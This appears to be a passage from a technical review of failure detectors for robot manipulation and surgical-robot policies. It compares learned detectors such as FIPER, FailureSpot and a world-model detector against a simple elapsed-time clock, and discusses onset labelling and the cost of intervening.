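The clock matched or exceeded FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. Its largest lead was on Push-T, where every failure ran to the 38-step limit. Both detectors caught nearly all the failures there, but the clock raised no alarm on 94% of successes, compared with only 44% for FIPER.

On the Stacking task, the clock never fired at the chosen settings, even though rollout length separates successes from failures almost perfectly. A simpler clock, which fires at the time by which 95% of the successful calibration rollouts had ended, caught 99% of the failures and flagged 3.5% of the successes. The first clock therefore scored low on this task more because of its threshold rule than because rollout length lacks information.

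On TWA, however, the clock did not significantly beat FIPER on any task. FIPER was clearly better on Stacking and Pretzel, and the difference on the other three tasks was within the margin of error. A length-based rule can still beat FIPER on TWA, as the best fixed step would have on Stacking and Push-T, but finding that step requires the lengths of the test rollouts.

FIPER's alarms may still come early on tasks where the clock scores well. Li and colleagues measured the share of FIPER's correct alarms that came only after 95% of the successful calibration rollouts would have ended. With α = 5%, the share was 3% on Stacking, 21% on Push-T, 22% on Sorting and 34% on Pretzel, but 70% on PushChair. PushChair also supplied most of the evidence for combining RND with action entropy, and FIPER's TWA on that task is practically the same as the clock's.

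When Li and colleagues chose FIPER's settings on separate rollouts, average TWA fell by 0.040 and average balanced accuracy by only 0.003. Most of the TWA drop came from the Pretzel task, where TWA fell by 0.153. With only 20 rollouts in that task, a setting can look good by chance.

STAC's running sum depends more directly on rollout length. In the 11 released sets that Li and colleagues could evaluate, a clock with STAC's calibration had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00. No version of STAC and no vision-language model was significantly better than the clock in any set. On the physical PushChair task, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 0.95 compared with the clock's 0.90, but with only 20 rollouts this difference could easily be due to chance.

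### Comparing rollouts that have lasted equally long

A fairer comparison evaluates all rollouts at the same elapsed time. Li and colleagues pick a fixed time, such as a quarter of the longest test rollout, keep the rollouts that are still running, and check which ones the detector has flagged by then. An alarm based only on elapsed time would flag either all of these rollouts or none, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

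At the quarter mark, FIPER scored 0.547 on Sorting and 0.601 on Stacking, both slightly but reliably above chance. It scored 0.533 on Push-T, where it was not reliably better than chance at the quarter, halfway or three-quarter mark. It scored 0.669 on Pretzel, but the 95% interval, from 0.49 to 0.84, includes chance. PushChair had too few successful runs still in progress to give a result.

RND-OE, FIPER's observation score, did at least as well alone, with 0.575 on Sorting and 0.650 on Stacking. By the quarter mark, the share of eventual failures it had flagged was 15 percentage points higher than the share of eventual successes on Sorting, and 30 points higher on Stacking. Novelty in the observation embedding therefore provides some information about the outcome beyond elapsed time, though far less than the full-rollout figures suggest.

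This comparison can also underrate a detector. It labels each rollout by its final outcome, so a rollout in which the robot drops a block at the three-quarter mark counts as a failure even at the quarter mark, when nothing may be wrong yet. By the later marks, more failures may have begun, but only the slower successes are still running, and they may look more like failures.

How detectors are compared can change which one an engineer would pick. On Sorting, selecting by accuracy over full rollouts favoured the clock or RND-A, the version of RND that scores actions. Selecting by accuracy at the quarter mark favoured RND-OE or RND-A, and this choice was 0.045 more accurate at that point on held-out rollouts. Cutting every rollout to the length of the shortest one, which is simpler, led to the same choices.

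*SAFE* already applied such a cut to each task separately, so its published results for RND and logpZO are less exposed to this problem than FIPER's balanced accuracy is. For one score based on a policy's action-token probabilities, Li and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC of 0.88 on full rollouts and 0.63 after the cut. Some of the problem remains when results from several tasks are pooled, because tasks differ in both length and failure rate. A clock still had a ROC-AUC of 0.59 on the pooled tasks.

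### Changing only the stopping rule

Li and colleagues tested the mechanism with 816 new simulated rollouts of GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot policy. Each rollout ran to a fixed time limit even if the robot had already succeeded. A clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.500 on the full rollouts and 0.965 after the researchers cut each successful rollout at the moment of success. The policy, scenes and motions were identical in both cases.

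They acknowledge that the experiment's setup nearly guarantees this result. Every failure lasts until the time limit, and the clock's threshold is based on the lengths of successes, so the clock must do well if successes end early. The experiment confirms that the stopping rule alone can produce high accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much a learned detector benefits from this rule.

A visual score, which measured how far the current image was from images of successful rollouts, also retained some signal when elapsed time provided none. Among rollouts still running at the three fixed times, its ROC-AUC was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68.

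The robot's joint positions and actions could carry the same signal without a camera. To test this, Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the robot's state and action history and another that also received image novelty. They froze both and ran 1,248 new rollouts of two tasks, placing a carrot and a spoon. At the quarter mark, image novelty raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.7717 to 0.7752. This gain of 0.0035 was statistically reliable but well below the 0.02 they had set in advance as practically useful. Accuracy fell slightly on the carrot task and rose on the spoon task.

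This is weak evidence against cameras in general. The visual input was a single number, the distance between features from a standard image network, and neither classifier used RND. The policy also chooses its actions from images, so the action history already contains some visual information. But the test is a useful standard for RND-OE, which no one has yet compared in this way with a classifier based on state and actions.

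### Elapsed time as a legitimate warning

If a task normally takes 20 seconds and the robot is still trying after 40, something is probably wrong. Li and colleagues stress that elapsed time is real information at the moment of decision, so it is legitimate for a detector to use it. But a paper is mistaken if it credits the resulting accuracy to images or actions.

A timer also takes almost no compute, needs no failure data and can have a conformal threshold like any other score. But it can't fire until most successful rollouts would have ended. It will catch a stalled robot, but too late to stop a gripper from crushing an object. A learned detector is therefore worth using only if it catches failures before a timer would, and any evaluation should include a timer for comparison.

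### Surgical failures with marked onsets

Marking when each failure begins lets researchers check whether an alarm responds to it. Huang and colleagues did this in their surgical-robot study, first submitted in July 2026. The study covered needle pickup and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and tissue retraction and shunt insertion on a physical da Vinci research robot. The 320 failed rollouts included 20 kinds of failure, from dropped needles to blood on the camera. Three people marked the onset of each failure separately for each camera, and the researchers averaged their times. For failures induced in simulation, they kept the original labels instead.

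A failure counts as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the onset. Huang and colleagues separately report alarms that occur only before the onset. The rule avoids counting an alarm on an unusual but harmless start as a detection, but it also excludes real early warnings. A rollout with an early alarm still counts as detected if the score exceeds the threshold again at or after the onset, even though a deployed robot would have stopped at the first alarm.

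The world-model detector caught 95.6% of failures with the wrist camera but only 46.2% with a fixed one. With the wrist camera, it caught 98.7% of induced failures and 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. Most of the test failures were induced, so the 95.6% figure is probably higher than a surgeon would see in ordinary use.

The delay averaged about a second but varied by type of failure. It was 0.07 seconds when the gripper lost its hold on tissue, 0.44 when it dropped a needle, and 3.44 when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. The wrist-camera detector was faster on average than every baseline, including RND and logpZO, on the failures that both it and that baseline caught in time.

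Marking when a failure begins doesn't by itself rule out that the alarm is tracking elapsed time. If a failed rollout runs long enough, an alarm at a fixed late step will also come after the onset and count as a detection. The short delays are better evidence, because a timer would fire half a second after a needle drops only by coincidence. The detector also receives only eight consecutive observations at a time, so it can't count steps directly. A timer baseline would have shown how much of the detection rate elapsed time alone could match, but Huang and colleagues did not include one.

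### FailureSpot's step-by-step labels

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) labels every step of a rollout. It uses ten long simulated tasks and three vision-language-action policies, with 500 rollouts per policy. People inspected the rollouts frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly deviated from the task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck. In failed rollouts, every step from then on counts as failure. If the robot recovered and succeeded, only the steps between the deviation and the recovery count as failure.

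Such labels take a lot of work, so FailureSpot trains on fewer of them. It first trains a small classifier on the policy's hidden states to predict a rough signal computed from the actions, which rises when successive action chunks disagree or when movements are large. People label only the rollouts on which the classifier is least certain, up to 15% of those available. FailureSpot then retrains the classifier on these labels.

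The human labels are essential. With π0, the rough signal alone gave a step-level ROC-AUC of 0.31 on unseen tasks, well below chance, and training on the selected labels raised it to 0.91. The rough signal probably did badly because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which makes successive plans look consistent.

The table compares the better of FailureSpot's two versions with the best baseline in each case, on the seven tasks absent from training.

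| Policy | Step-level ROC-AUC, FailureSpot | Step-level ROC-AUC, best baseline | Rollout-level ROC-AUC, FailureSpot | Rollout-level ROC-AUC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.818 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST | 0.858 | 0.839 | 0.826 | 0.811 |
| OpenVLA | 0.665 | 0.677 | 0.561 | 0.585 |

The advantage is large for π0, small for π0-FAST and absent for OpenVLA. OpenVLA generates one action at a time, so it produces no overlapping plans to compare.

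Ma and colleagues treat early alarms more favourably than Huang and colleagues do. They consider an alarm ideal if it comes at the onset of failure or slightly before, and report that FailureSpot's average alarm, at its most accurate setting, came before the average onset. But averages can hide large errors. If two failures both begin at step 50 and the alarms come at steps 10 and 80, the average alarm comes at step 45, which looks like a slightly early warning. The step-level accuracy also penalises the slightly early alarms they consider ideal, because it counts every flagged step before the onset as a false alarm.

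Step-level labels don't remove the effect of elapsed time either. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed after 60 steps, and the others run for 100 steps and start to fail after step 50. Nearly all failure steps then come later than nearly all normal ones, so an alarm that only counted steps would have a step-level ROC-AUC of 0.99. Ma and colleagues did not test such an alarm, so part of FailureSpot's accuracy could come from hidden states that reflect how long the robot has been working. Comparing failing and normal steps with the same step number would show how large that part is.

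### Prediction, detection and useful intervention

An alarm can be valuable in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. Early prediction means the alarm fires before the onset of failure, and more often in rollouts that will fail than in rollouts that have run equally long and will succeed. Prompt detection means it fires soon after the onset. A benefit from intervening means the robot does better with the alarm than without it. Huang and colleagues provide good evidence of prompt detection for their world model. There is much less evidence for early prediction, and Li and colleagues conclude that their tests do not establish it.

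Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested the benefit of intervening by saving simulator states throughout each rollout, then returning to them and trying different responses. For 66 failures of one policy, they looked for a saved state from which the robot still had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Only 14 failures had such a state if the policy simply continued, but 34 did if the robot could also back off and try again. With that option, the last such state typically came at step 64 of 220, so an alarm near the time limit would be too late for backing off and retrying.

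They also calculated when it pays to stop the robot and start over. Let p be the share of rollouts that fail, d the detection rate, c the cost of one step, T_f the length of a failed rollout and t_d the average time of a correct alarm. Stopping saves money only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (cost of one false alarm),

where the cost of a false alarm includes the reset and the new attempt. The researchers set the cost of a reset at ten times that of a typical successful attempt. For a policy that failed in 13.7% of rollouts, even a perfect detector that fired at the first step could afford a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. A conformal threshold with α = 5% could therefore cost more than it saves. The monitor that tracked the gripper's progress could afford 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.3%.

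None of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set was reliably cheaper than never intervening once the researchers allowed for correlation between variants of the same task. In a separate analysis, a *SAFE*-style classifier saved money in some settings with frequent failures. For the policy above, always stopping the robot at step 168 cost about the same as never intervening, and less than acting on the progress monitor. The monitors did not include an RND detector.

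These results depend heavily on how bad a failure is. The model counts time and resets but not damage. If an early stop also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, then by the same calculation a perfect detector could raise false alarms in about 14% of successful rollouts instead of 3%.
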